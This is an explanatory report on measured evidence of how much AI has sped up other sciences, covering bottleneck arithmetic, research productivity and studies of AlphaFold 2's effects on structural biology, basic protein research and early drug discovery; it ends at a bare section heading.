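# How much AI has sped up other sciences so far: the measured evidence

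## What counts as a speed-up and how it is measured

Scientists in many fields now use artificial intelligence (AI). Some systems are specialised models, which do one scientific task. The best known is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Others are general-purpose models, chiefly the large language models behind chat assistants, which can search the literature, write code or draft a paper in almost any discipline. A gain that AI brings to a field other than AI research is called a spillover. Economists and scientists have begun to measure how large these spillovers are.

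Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* collects some of the very large gains claimed by people who build AI systems. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described the achievement of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Amodei was forecasting the pace of a whole science, while Hassabis was counting the labour for a single task, predicting the structures of about 200 million proteins, at perhaps five years of doctoral work each. Nobody was ever going to do all that work, and nobody had asked for many of those structures.

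### Four levels of measurement

Suppose a laboratory runs a 100-day project on how bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. The group spends 45 days growing and treating samples, 15 days waiting for a shared instrument, and 40 days analysing the data. Now an AI tool does the analysis in under an hour.

The fall from 40 days to an hour is a task speed-up, meaning a gain in time or cost on one step of the research. Output per researcher is the number of projects or papers each person finishes in a year. It rises by much less, because the bacteria grow no faster than before. Field output is what all the laboratories working on resistance produce together in a year. In other fields it might be counted in solved protein structures, verified materials or proved theorems. Downstream output is what other people make from a field's results, which here would mean new antibiotics and elsewhere might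 mean products or working chips.

A gain at one level may not carry over to the next. Output per researcher can double while field output stays flat, if the faster groups publish what slower groups would have found a few months later, or if funders respond by paying for fewer people. A field can also publish more papers on resistance without helping drug companies, if what the companies lack is something else. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, cites AlphaFold as a radical gain on a narrow task that does little by itself to speed up drug design. That is an economist's judgement, made in passing, and the relevant measurements come from structural biology and from drug companies.

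### The bottleneck formula

The gap between a task speed-up and the pace of a whole project follows from simple arithmetic. Let a project last T days, and let a share s of that time go to the step that AI improves. If the step becomes k times faster, it takes sT/k days, while everything else still takes (1 − s)T days. The project as a whole then runs faster by a factor of

T / ((1 − s)T + sT/k) = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

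As k grows without limit, s/k approaches zero and the factor approaches 1/(1 − s). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computer speed in 1967. In the bacteria laboratory s is 0.4, so the factor cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

| Analysis becomes faster by | Days for analysis | Days for the whole project | Project becomes faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
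| 2 times | 20 | 80 | 1.25 times |
| 10 times | 4 | 64 | 1.56 times |
| 1,000 times | 0.04 | 60.04 | 1.67 times |
| no limit | 0 | 60 | 1.67 times |

Going from a tenfold to a thousandfold gain saves less than four days. The 60 days of growing and waiting now limit the project, however fast the rest becomes. If the group could halve them, the project would take 30 days, 3.3 times faster than at the start. The size of s matters far more than the size of k. A tool that removes 90 percent of a project's time allows a tenfold gain, and one that removes 99 percent allows a hundredfold gain.

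History gives some reason to take the formula seriously outside computing. Benjamin Jones remarks that inverting one large matrix by hand, a routine step in statistics, would take him a lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute. Economics has not advanced nearly that fast, partly because someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Charles Jones (2026) similarly notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

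The formula can overstate or understate the gain from faster analysis. It assumes that each step waits for the one before. If the group already analysed one batch while the next was growing, removing the analysis would save less than 40 days. It also assumes that the project stays the same size. A laboratory with nearly instant analysis might keep its 100-day schedule and attempt a much larger study, an argument known to computer scientists as Gustafson's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies both laws to work done with AI, treats the share of a job that is new, and so still needs human thought, as the part that no tool shortens. Gustafson's argument is a good one where more analysis of the same samples yields more knowledge, but it helps little where samples are scarce.

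A laboratory can also get past the ceiling by moving its budget. Benjamin Jones models research as many tasks whose results combine as a harmonic mean, an average dominated by its smallest values. Suppose machines account for a third of spending and become infinitely productive. Removing their third of the burden raises output by a factor of 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5. The laboratory can then spend the freed third of its budget on the remaining tasks, which raises output by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25. If AI can do only half of what the machines do, because the rest is microscopes, centrifuges and buildings, the total gain falls to 1.44.

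These are the gains from improving machines at tasks they already do. If infinitely capable AI also takes over a quarter of the tasks that people now perform, the model allows a gain of at most a factor of 4, or 225 if it takes over nine tenths. The reliability of these figures depends on whether the harmonic mean is the right average. In 2019, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated which average fits hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the result for the median field was close to the harmonic mean. But they compared teams made up of different people, so the estimate applies to machines only by analogy.

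The maximum speed-up is also higher if AI speeds up the physical steps. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) uses suggested maximum speed-ups of about 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical ones, taken from optimistic scenarios in the literature. It also includes expert ratings of the reasons practice might fall short of them. Applied to the bacteria project, with all 60 remaining days counted as physical work, these figures give 0.4 days plus 2.4 days, which is about 36 times faster. The whole difference between 1.67 and 36 comes from the assumed speed-up of laboratory work.

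### Research productivity

A before-and-after comparison needs an estimate of what would have happened without AI, because the pace of research changes even without it. Research productivity is the output of new ideas or results per unit of research effort. In the growth model that the economist Paul Romer published in 1990, which EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains for lay readers, the growth of ideas depends on the number of researchers and how efficiently they work. The growth of ideas can therefore hold steady while efficiency falls, if the number of researchers rises fast enough.

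Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found across industries, products and firms that it takes more and more research effort to sustain the same rate of progress. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping that doubling going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, they estimate that research effort across the United States economy must double every 13 years to keep growth at the same rate.

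A flat line after an AI tool arrives therefore doesn't necessarily mean the tool had no effect. If productivity halves every 13 years, a one-off gain of 1.67 times, the most that faster analysis could give the bacteria laboratory, makes up for about nine and a half years of decline. A field could receive that gain in full and show no visible jump. Conversely, output that rises after a tool appears may only reflect more people and money, so a count of results is of little use unless effort is counted too.

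*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes this diagnosis. It tracks the patents of all United States firms over 45 years and finds that patents per unit of research spending rose, while firms grew less for a given growth in patents. If patents are a fair stand-in for ideas, the problem lies between ideas and their use, and producing ideas more cheaply would not fix it. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about patents, and firms can patent more for legal or strategic reasons without inventing more. The two papers disagree largely because one judges research by the growth that follows it and the other counts patents, which is close to the difference between downstream output and field output.

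### Comparing those who got the tool with those who did not

Most of the better studies of AI in science use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by an event with the change in a group affected less or not at all. The second group's change serves as an estimate of how the first group would have changed without the event.

Suppose an AI tool covers half the topics in a growing field. Each half of the field produced 100 papers in the year before the tool arrived, and each would have produced 120 the year after without it. The table shows two possible outcomes.

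| Papers per year | Before | After, if the tool adds papers | After, if the tool only moves effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics the tool covers | 100 | 140 | 130 |
| Topics it does not cover | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Difference-in-differences | | 40 − 20 = 20 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| All topics together | 200 | 260 | 240 |

Both columns give an estimate of 20 papers. Where the tool adds papers, the field ends with 260 instead of the 240 it would have had. Where the tool only moves effort, scientists write ten fewer papers on uncovered topics and ten more on covered ones, so the field still ends with 240. The method measures a relative change, which can come from a shift of attention as easily as from new output. The two cases can be told apart only by the bottom row, and in real data nobody observes the 240 papers that would have been written without the tool. The method can also miss a real gain,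 because a tool that raised output by the same amount on covered and uncovered topics would produce an estimate of zero.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed alike without the tool. Researchers check this by looking at whether the groups changed in parallel in earlier years. They also have to choose whether to compare changes in the number of papers or percentage changes. If one group of topics yields 1,000 papers a year and another yields 50, and both grow by 10 percent, the first adds 100 papers and the second adds 5. Comparing the number of papers added would then show a gap of 95 that has nothing to do with any tool, so studies of groups of very different sizes usually compare growth rates.

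Simpler studies compare scientists who use AI with scientists who do not. Their main weakness is the selection effect, a misleading gap that arises when people who adopt a tool already differed from those who do not. The newsletter Programmable Mutter, in *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, summarises work showing that scientists who use AI write more papers, receive more citations and win promotion sooner, but describes these links as "associational rather than causal". Early adopters may have had bigger grants, more students or better programming skills all along. If they publish six papers a year and their colleagues publish four, we need to know how many they published before they adopted the tool. Tracking the same people over time removes fixed differences like these, but it does not help when a scientist takes up AI just as a new grant arrives. Assigning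 the tool at random removes both problems but is hard to do across a whole discipline.

Even a well-designed comparison can miss a speed-up if it is made too early. If a tool appears in January 2024, a project that starts at once takes 18 months, and journals need another nine to review and publish the paper, the first results come out in April 2026. A study of publications up to the end of 2025 would find nothing, however good the tool. Curators also enter papers into databases months or years late, so the latest years in a chart can show a slump that later disappears. New drugs take longer still, commonly more than ten years to reach patients. A null result within a year or two of a tool's release is therefore weak evidence about its effect on a field's output and almost no evidence about its effect on new drugs.

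### Accelerating returns and takeoff speed

Accelerating returns is the claim that each gain in technology makes the next gain come faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that when AI carries out AI research, progress speeds up as long as r, the returns to research effort, is above one and fades when r is below one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this could compress decades of progress into years, but that experts disagree about whether it will happen.

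Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and how quickly the world changes as a result. A fast takeoff would take months or a few years, and a slow one would take decades. The two speeds can differ, since AI could improve very quickly at AI research while medicine or energy, with their own bottlenecks, changed more slowly.

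## Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, called the protein's structure. This shape largely determines which molecules the protein can bind and work with, and how a mutation might break it. Most drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein, so drug designers want to know the pocket's shape. In 1989 researchers published the structure of an enzyme that HIV needs to multiply. Chemists designed molecules to fit its binding site, and in 1995 US regulators approved the first drug of this kind, saquinavir.

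Biologists can now cheaply read a protein's amino acid sequence from DNA. Working out how the chain folds is much harder, because even a small protein could in principle take more shapes than anyone could search. Predicting the shape from the sequence remained an open problem for half a century. AlphaFold 2 then quickly made working out a protein's structure, an expensive but well-defined task, nearly free, and economists have been measuring the consequences since.

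### Solving a structure by experiment

To determine a protein's structure by experiment, a laboratory first copies the protein's gene into cells that will produce it, then purifies enough of the protein to work with. In X-ray crystallography, which produced about three quarters of recent structures, researchers grow the protein into a crystal, fire X-rays at it and work out its structure from the pattern of scattered rays. In cryo-electron microscopy, or cryo-EM, they freeze many copies of the protein in a thin film of ice and combine hundreds of thousands of images. A third method, nuclear magnetic resonance, suits small proteins.

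Projects can fail at any stage, and many do. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) puts the cost of one structure at $100,000 to $300,000 and the time at months to years. The Protein Structure Initiative, an American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017 and aimed for high volume, produced finished structures for fewer than 3 percent of its chosen targets.

Structural biologists put finished structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates from the 1970s. Journals have required this since the 1990s, so the archive holds nearly every published structure. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, estimate that it covers about 130,000 different proteins. Sequence databases list hundreds of millions, so fewer than one known protein in a thousand has an experimental structure.

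### What AlphaFold 2 does

AlphaFold 2 starts from the target protein's sequence, aligned with related sequences from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a compensating mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close in space. A neural network combines this evidence with patterns learned from experimental structures released before the end of April 2018. It estimates the distances and angles between amino acids, then refines them over several rounds into a full set of coordinates. AlphaFold 2 can also use the known structure of a related protein as a template, but it does almost as well without one. It is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives because it has fewer sequences to compare.

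AlphaFold's accuracy was tested at CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, a contest that computational biologists have run every two years since 1994. Entrants predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. The main score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close to their true positions. The assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. Up to 2016, winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in November 2020.

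In July 2021 Google DeepMind released the code and a free database of about 365,000 predicted structures, including nearly every human protein. The database grew by 560,000 structures in December 2021 and passed 200 million in July 2022. It leaves out viral proteins, for safety reasons, and very long chains. Every amino acid in a prediction has a confidence score from 0 to 100. A score above 90 means very high confidence, above 70 means the backbone of the chain is reliable, and below 50 usually means a floppy stretch with no fixed shape.

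A researcher who only needs a protein's resting shape can now download a predicted structure instead of running an experiment that takes months and costs $100,000 or more. Few tasks in any science have been sped up as much. Measured by the number of proteins with a usable model, the field's output rose more than a thousandfold in a year. The studies that follow use stricter measures, such as experimental structures, papers and drug tests.

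### The count of experimental structures

Once predictions were available, laboratories might have stopped solving proteins whose shape they could download, or they might have solved more because the work had become easier. Hill and Stein counted the structures that laboratories deposited from 2017 to March 2024, stopping there because depositors may keep a structure private for up to a year. They excluded batches of near-identical structures and proteins from the Covid-19 virus, which left 61,638 structures.

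The number of structures deposited per quarter stayed about the same after July 2021, or rose slightly. The number of papers reporting such structures also held steady, including those in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. Over 60 percent of the deposits near the end of the period rest on data collected after July 2021, so laboratories were not just clearing a backlog.

Hill and Stein also checked whether experimenters had moved to proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts badly, using the confidence score of the prediction for each protein solved. The average score fell by one point, compared with a spread of more than ten points between proteins, so the field as a whole barely shifted. An average can hide smaller shifts, however. Jerry Qian's *AI in the Lab* (2026) compared proteins within narrow classes and found that structural biologists did turn away from proteins with an average confidence above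 90, especially where few other scientists had a use for the structure.

AlphaFold 2 may have had an effect even though the number of deposited structures stayed level. Some laboratories may have dropped projects while others sped up, leaving the total unchanged. The count also has no comparison group, so deposits might have fallen or risen without AlphaFold 2. Hill and Stein count structures, not the hours or money spent on them, so their count would not change if a laboratory solved as many proteins with a smaller team.

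### Predicted structures as starting models

Crystallographers quickly began using the predictions to help recover information missing from X-ray data. A detector records the strength of each scattered wave but not its phase (where its peaks and troughs fall), and nobody can calculate the structure without the phases. Researchers usually estimate the phases by molecular replacement. They take the known structure of a similar protein, find the position in the crystal that best fits the measured pattern, calculate the phases that this structure would produce there, and use them as a first guess to refine. Nearly 90 percent of the X-ray structures in Hill and Stein's sample rely on this method.

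The method starts from a similar structure. As a rule of thumb, the protein it comes from should share at least 30 percent of its sequence with the one being solved. Before 2021, the starting structure had to come from experiment, and a protein with no solved relative required slower and harder techniques. A good prediction can now serve as the starting structure. Hill and Stein sorted X-ray structures by how closely each protein matched its nearest relative already in the archive.

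| Similarity to the nearest solved protein | Used molecular replacement before July 2021 | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | just under 50 percent | up 21 points |
| above 0, up to 33 percent | over 70 percent | up 12 points |
| above 33 percent | about 90 percent | up 5 to 7 points |

The use of molecular replacement increased most where researchers had lacked a starting model. It had been about 40 points lower for proteins without a relative above the 30 percent line than for proteins with one. That gap began to close only when the predictions came out, and by early 2024 it was below ten points. Depositors usually state which starting model they used. By the end of the period, more than half of those working without a solved relative named an AlphaFold prediction, compared with a tenth of those who had one. Given this timing and pattern, it is hard to think of a cause other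 than the predictions.

The gain covers a small part of the field's work. About 87 percent of the proteins deposited since 2017 already had a close enough relative in the archive, so most projects were never held up by the lack of a starting model. For the rest, a better starting model speeds up only the calculation at the end. The researcher still has to produce the protein, purify it and grow the crystal, and most targets fail at these stages. In the bottleneck formula, the share *s* was small, so a near-total saving on that step could not raise the yearly count much.

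### Why laboratories still run experiments

One reason is accuracy. In 2024, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones and estimated that about 10 percent of the amino acids AlphaFold 2 places with very high confidence are meaningfully out of place. Such errors hardly matter for deciding what family a protein belongs to, but they can matter a great deal to a chemist trying to fit a molecule into a pocket, because one misplaced side chain can change the pocket's shape.

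A second reason is that proteins move. Many work by switching between shapes, as when a channel opens and closes, but AlphaFold 2 typically predicts a single default state. Biologists often want to know a protein's shape under particular conditions, such as with a drug bound to it, attached to a partner protein or a stretch of DNA, holding a metal ion, sitting in a membrane, or in a more acidic solution. An experimenter can set up those conditions and observe the shape. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, predicts complexes of proteins with DNA, small molecules and ions, so it may overcome some of these limitations.

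Hill and Stein also raise the possibility that structural biologists prefer to keep solving structures, since they have spent their careers learning to do it and many have tenure. Good journals still publish the results at the same rate as before, which is some evidence against this explanation, but their editors and referees value the same skills.

### Proteins with good predictions and proteins with poor ones

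If experimenters now concentrate on what predictions leave out, the kinds of structure they deposit should have changed. Mohnen and Gans tested this on 530,495 proteins, tracked yearly from 2017 to 2025. They calculated each protein's coverage, the share of its chain that AlphaFold 2 predicts with a confidence of at least 70. They used difference-in-differences to estimate whether deposits after 2021 rose more for proteins with higher coverage.

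A fully covered protein received an estimated 41 percent more deposits than it would have with no coverage. For proteins that already had a structure before 2017, follow-up deposits rose by 64 percent. The number of first structures for previously unsolved proteins did not rise.

These percentages describe an extreme contrast, since hardly any protein has zero coverage and the average is 87 percent. The estimated difference between the best-covered and worst-covered quarters of proteins is 14 percent for all deposits and 21 percent for follow-ups, which is a fairer measure of how much AlphaFold 2 changed laboratories' ordinary choices.

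The result also depends on the statistical controls. In the raw data, total deposits rose most for the proteins with the lowest coverage, the opposite of the main finding. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to better cryo-EM equipment, which made it easier to solve large and membrane-bound proteins that AlphaFold 2 tends to cover poorly. They therefore allow deposits to follow separate paths after 2021 for proteins that differ in length, family size, earlier popularity and history of cryo-EM work. This correction is sensible, but the 41 percent estimate could still be wrong if they missed other influences.

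Mohnen and Gans's breakdown by type of experiment fits the reasons laboratories keep doing experiments. Among follow-ups on well-covered proteins, deposits that capture a new shape or a bound molecule nearly doubled. Deposits that only extend or sharpen the known fold rose by 23 percent, an estimate that is hard to distinguish from noise. Deposits that re-measure a known fold without adding anything new rose most, by 176 percent. Some of these may be worthwhile checks on a prediction that somebody wants to build on, and others may be easy repeats, but they cannot fully separate the two.

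### Researchers who use it and researchers who do not

A third group of results compares researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 with those who do not. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) analyze 5 million publications, patents, clinical articles and protein structures for the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group. They count researchers as building on AlphaFold 2 if their papers cite its core publications, directly or through a chain of citations, and compare them with similar structural biologists. Researchers who built on it deposited structures at a rate 45 to 49 percent higher, but published only 2.5 percent more papers. Laboratories that built on it published 5.1 percent more, which is only marginally significant.

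According to Innovation Growth Lab's project page, *Impacts of AI in Science*, the study was commissioned with support from Google DeepMind, and the lab kept full control of the methods and analysis. Selection is a bigger worry than the funding. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier careers, but they say they cannot tell whether AlphaFold 2 made people more productive or whether productive people took it up. They also ran the same comparison for other leading methods in structural biology, including some that don't use AI. Users of those methods had about the same gain in papers as AlphaFold 2 users, but a smaller gain in structures. The small gain in papers therefore seems to come with any fashionable new method, or with the kind of scientist who adopts one.

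*The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Yu, 2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing all structural biologists, whether or not they adopted AlphaFold 2, with life scientists in other fields. Structural biologists' number of publications did not change, but their new projects drew 10 percent more citations, and they published 4 percent more papers in high-impact journals. The gains went disproportionately to highly cited scientists, who were twice as likely as less-cited ones to successfully incorporate AlphaFold 2 into their research.

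Put next to each other, these findings seem to conflict.

| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | All deposits before and after July 2021 | Roughly level |
| Mohnen and Gans | Fully covered proteins against proteins with no coverage | 41 percent more deposits |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 against those who do not | 45 to 49 percent more deposits |
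| Yu | Structural biologists against other life scientists | Same number of papers |

Differences in what the studies compare explain most of the conflict. If laboratories only moved projects from badly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, Mohnen and Gans would find an increase, but a count of the whole field would show no increase.

A real gain among users could also barely show in the total. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found that about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 came from papers citing AlphaFold 2. If users deposited 47 percent more because of the tool, their 20 or so out of every 100 structures would otherwise have been about 14, and the field's total would be about 7 percent higher than without it. A rise of that size, spread over three years, would be hard to detect in quarterly counts and is consistent with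 Hill and Stein's "if not slightly higher". If part of the 47 percent is due to selection, the rise would be smaller still.

The gap between 45 percent more structures and 2.5 percent more papers has a simpler explanation. Papers in Hill and Stein's sample report a little over two structures each, and much of what these researchers publish contains no new structure. A researcher who solves a protein bound to each of three different molecules, rather than to just one, deposits two more structures without publishing another paper.

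### Familiar or unfamiliar proteins

Researchers disagree more about whether AlphaFold 2 has led scientists towards less-studied proteins or back to well-known ones. Sun, Choi and Yin grouped proteins in the archive that share at least 70 percent of their sequence. They call a deposit novel if nobody had deposited a member of its group more than a year earlier. The novel share of structural projects had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after the release of AlphaFold 2, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend.

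Two further findings point to AlphaFold 2 as the cause. The change occurred mostly among proteins with confident predictions. Papers that cite AlphaFold 2 also studied 38 percent more novel sequences than papers from the same period that do not, and the trend among the non-citing papers shows no break.

This evidence has two weaknesses. The 4.4 points measure the gap from a straight-line projection, but a shrinking share has to level off at some point. Citation is also a flawed marker, because researchers working on a protein with no solved relative have the most use for a prediction, and so the most reason to cite AlphaFold 2, even if they would have chosen that protein anyway.

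Mohnen and Gans reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their data, an unsolved protein has about a 0.2 percent chance per year of getting its first structure, and after 2021 that chance was about 31 percent lower for fully covered proteins. They treat this estimate cautiously because they also found a decline when they tested 2016 as a false release date for AlphaFold 2, so part of the trend is older than the tool. They are more confident that the remaining first structures shifted towards proteins with a close relative already solved and away from remote ones. For fully covered proteins, deposits that opened up a new group of sequences fell by 49 percent, and deposits showing a new kind of fold fell by 62 percent.

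The papers disagree partly because they define "novel" differently. Sun, Choi and Yin count a protein as novel even if it shares 60 percent of its sequence with a solved one. Mohnen and Gans would place that protein in a well-mapped area, since two proteins that share more than 30 percent nearly always have the same fold. Both papers could be right if scientists are solving more proteins that are slightly new and fewer that are very new. The samples also differ. Sun and colleagues measure a share of all projects in the archive, while Mohnen and Gans follow a fixed list of well-documented proteins.

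One disagreement remains after accounting for these differences. Sun and colleagues find a shift towards new proteins where AlphaFold 2 is confident, while Mohnen and Gans find that first structures became rarer there. Both use a confidence score of 70 as the dividing line, so the cut-off cannot explain the difference. Qian's finding that experimenters left very well-predicted proteins alone is more consistent with Mohnen and Gans. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's finding that users deposit structures less like the known ones supports Sun and colleagues, though it has the selection problem already described. Applying both definitions of novelty to the same deposits, with the same controls, would do much to settle the disagreement.

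Two ideas about where a prediction is most useful underlie these numbers. In Sun and colleagues' model, AlphaFold 2 raises the odds of success most for remote proteins, where scientists had the least information, and so makes risky projects more attractive. In Mohnen and Gans's model, a prediction already provides what a first experiment would have discovered, which removes much of the reward for doing that experiment. Both effects surely exist, and the dispute is about which is larger.

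This shift in which structures laboratories study affects later AI systems, because they learn from experimental structures. Laboratories now supply more examples of moving proteins and bound molecules, which newer models need. If Mohnen and Gans are right, laboratories also supply fewer examples from unexplored protein families, and later models cannot get such examples from AlphaFold 2's predictions.

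### Basic research on newly predicted proteins

Most people who use protein structures never determine one themselves. To study these users, Hill and Stein turned to SwissProt, a catalogue of about 570,000 proteins in which trained biologists link each protein to the papers that add to knowledge of it. They excluded papers that report structures, which left work on what proteins do, when cells make them and how they contribute to disease. Only 8 percent of the proteins had an experimental structure before July 2021. Predictions added little for those proteins but provided the first structural information for many of the others.

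Andrea Pauli's laboratory had found that Bouncer, a protein on the zebrafish egg, is essential for fertilisation, but could not explain how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold 2 predicted a structure for Tmem81, a protein that nobody had connected with reproduction. The team used it to guess that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that binds Bouncer, and confirmed this by experiment.

Across the catalogue, papers on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to papers on solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein count a paper that deals with several proteins. By 2024 the relative increase had reached 35 to 40 percent. The comparison uses growth rates because solved proteins already had 9 to 18 times as many papers each. If a protein also counts as solved when a fairly distant relative has a structure, the estimates drop to 7 to 17 percent.

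In a March 2026 draft, Hill and Stein reported a relative rise of about 23 percent. But work on unsolved proteins had already been slowly gaining on work on solved ones between 2017 and 2021, before anyone had the predictions. They estimated this drift from those years, removed it from the later ones and still found a significant jump. For the April version they changed several choices at once, such as dropping proteins that AlphaFold 2 had not predicted and counting a protein as solved if a near-identical one was. The drift no longer appears, and the estimated rise is 22 percent. The jump is evidently robust, but the exact figure is less certain because the drift depends on such choices.

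The 22 percent rise in papers on unsolved proteins is relative to papers on solved ones. Hill and Stein's coefficients imply that the yearly number of catalogued papers was about 39 percent lower after 2021 for solved proteins and about 26 percent lower for unsolved ones. Both numbers fell because curators are behind in cataloguing recent papers. The estimate is therefore evidence that attention shifted towards unsolved proteins, but not that the total grew. Unsolved proteins accounted for roughly 44 percent of catalogued papers before the release. If every extra paper on them was a true addition and work on solved proteins was unaffected, a 22 percent rise would amount to about 10 percent more basic research on proteins. If scientists only switched topics, there would be no increase in the total.

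Papers on unsolved proteins are about 50 percent more likely than papers on solved ones to cite AlphaFold 2, as one would expect if it caused the shift toward studying them. But by 2024 only about 2 percent of all protein papers cited it. If the tool produced a 35 percent rise in work on unsolved proteins, the great majority of the extra papers must have used it without citing it, or followed leads that others found with it. Hill and Stein suspect that many authors neglect the citation. That is plausible for a free reference database, but the rise could also have other causes.

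Sun and colleagues found a similar shift using a different method, which makes the finding more believable. They used GPT-4o-mini, a language model, to identify 248,191 papers that probably relied on structural information. The share of these papers about genes whose proteins had no solved structure had been falling until 2021. By 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above the old trend, or 5.2 points when they used papers with no structural content as a comparison group. Work on long-neglected human genes also rose, by 29 percent relative to 2020.

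### Drug screening, patents and clinical citations

Once researchers have good evidence that a protein plays a part in a disease, they test which small molecules bind to it. The public database ChEMBL has collected over 24 million published results of such tests. Hill and Stein repeated their comparison using these tests instead of papers and found no detectable shift towards newly predicted proteins, with an estimated change of 2 percent.

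The standard error on that 2 percent implies a 95 percent range from a fall of about 22 percent to a rise of about 34 percent, which is wide enough to include a rise as large as the one in basic research. The data are noisy because drug testing is concentrated on very few proteins. Only about 1 percent of the proteins in the sample had any recorded test, while the serotonin transporter, on which many antidepressants act, has more than 16,000. Companies also keep much of their testing private. So the study found no sign of an effect on early drug research, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

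If the effect really is absent so far, the newly predicted proteins may still be useful as drug targets. Hill and Stein cite an American government programme which estimates that up to 4,500 human proteins could respond to drugs, and approved drugs target only about 15 percent of them. They think it more likely that a protein's shape alone is not enough to start developing a drug. Companies want proof that the protein drives a disease, which requires slow work in cells and animals. The number of papers linking proteins with unsolved structures to disease rose sharply towards 2024, so this work may be under way. Any new drugs would still have to pass clinical trials.

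Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers building on AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in a clinical article. They were also 23 to 34 percent more likely to be cited in a patent, about the same advantage as for other leading methods in the field. The doubling starts from a small base. By March 2025, the study had found nearly 41,000 papers that build directly on the main AlphaFold 2 papers, but only 267 clinical publications and 607 patents that do.

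Google DeepMind (2025) repeats the doubling in its own account of AlphaFold's impact. It also describes the rise in deposits as a rise in "novel" structures, although the 45 to 49 percent covers every experimental structure that users submitted. Its summary omits a less favourable result from the same report. When Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tracked researchers instead of single papers, those who had adopted AlphaFold 2 gained no more clinical citations than those who had not.

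## Drug discovery

Drug development usually takes 10 to 15 years, and knowing a protein's structure helps near the start. Over the past decade, some companies have used AI for much more of the early work, from choosing which protein to target to designing the molecule. Dozens of their molecules have now been through human trials, which show how much speeding up laboratory tasks has helped bring drugs closer to patients.

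### From target to approved drug

A project begins with a target, usually a protein that helps cause a disease. Chemists look for molecules that bind to it, then alter the best ones until they are potent, dissolve well, last long enough in the body and have little effect on other proteins. The company picks one as its candidate and tests it for toxicity in animals. If regulators agree, trials in people begin. Phase 1 tests safety, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase 3 tests this more rigorously in hundreds or thousands of them.

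| Stage | Typical time | Share of projects that pass | Main uses of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From target to candidate | 2.5 to 4 years | about 50 percent | choosing targets, designing molecules |
| Animal safety tests | about 1 year | about 70 percent | predicting toxicity |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52 percent | few |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29 percent | choosing the disease or type of patient |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58 percent | finding trial sites and patients |
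| Regulators' review | 1.3 years | 91 percent | drafting documents |

The time to a candidate is the industry benchmark that Insilico Medicine (2026), an AI drug company, compares itself with. The pass rates before Phase 1 are estimates that Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010. The figures from Phase 1 onwards are averages for 2011 to 2020 from BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, and their pass rates mean that about 8 of every 100 drugs entering Phase 1 reach the market. Cancer drugs do worse. A review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, cites an estimate that their three trial phases average 10.8 years and that fewer than 5 percent get through all three.

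Another review, *AI in Drug Discovery*, puts the usual time from target to Phase 1 at three to six years. The midpoint of 4.5 years plus 10.5 years for trials and review gives a total of 15 years, so the pre-clinical share s is 0.3. By the bottleneck formula, if AI halved the pre-clinical time, the whole path would be 1/(0.7 + 0.15), or 1.18, times as fast, and the drug would arrive after 12.75 years. If AI made the pre-clinical work instant, the factor would be 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43, and the drug would still take 10.5 years. Halving the trial and review time instead would cut the total further, to 9.75 years.

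### Rentosertib

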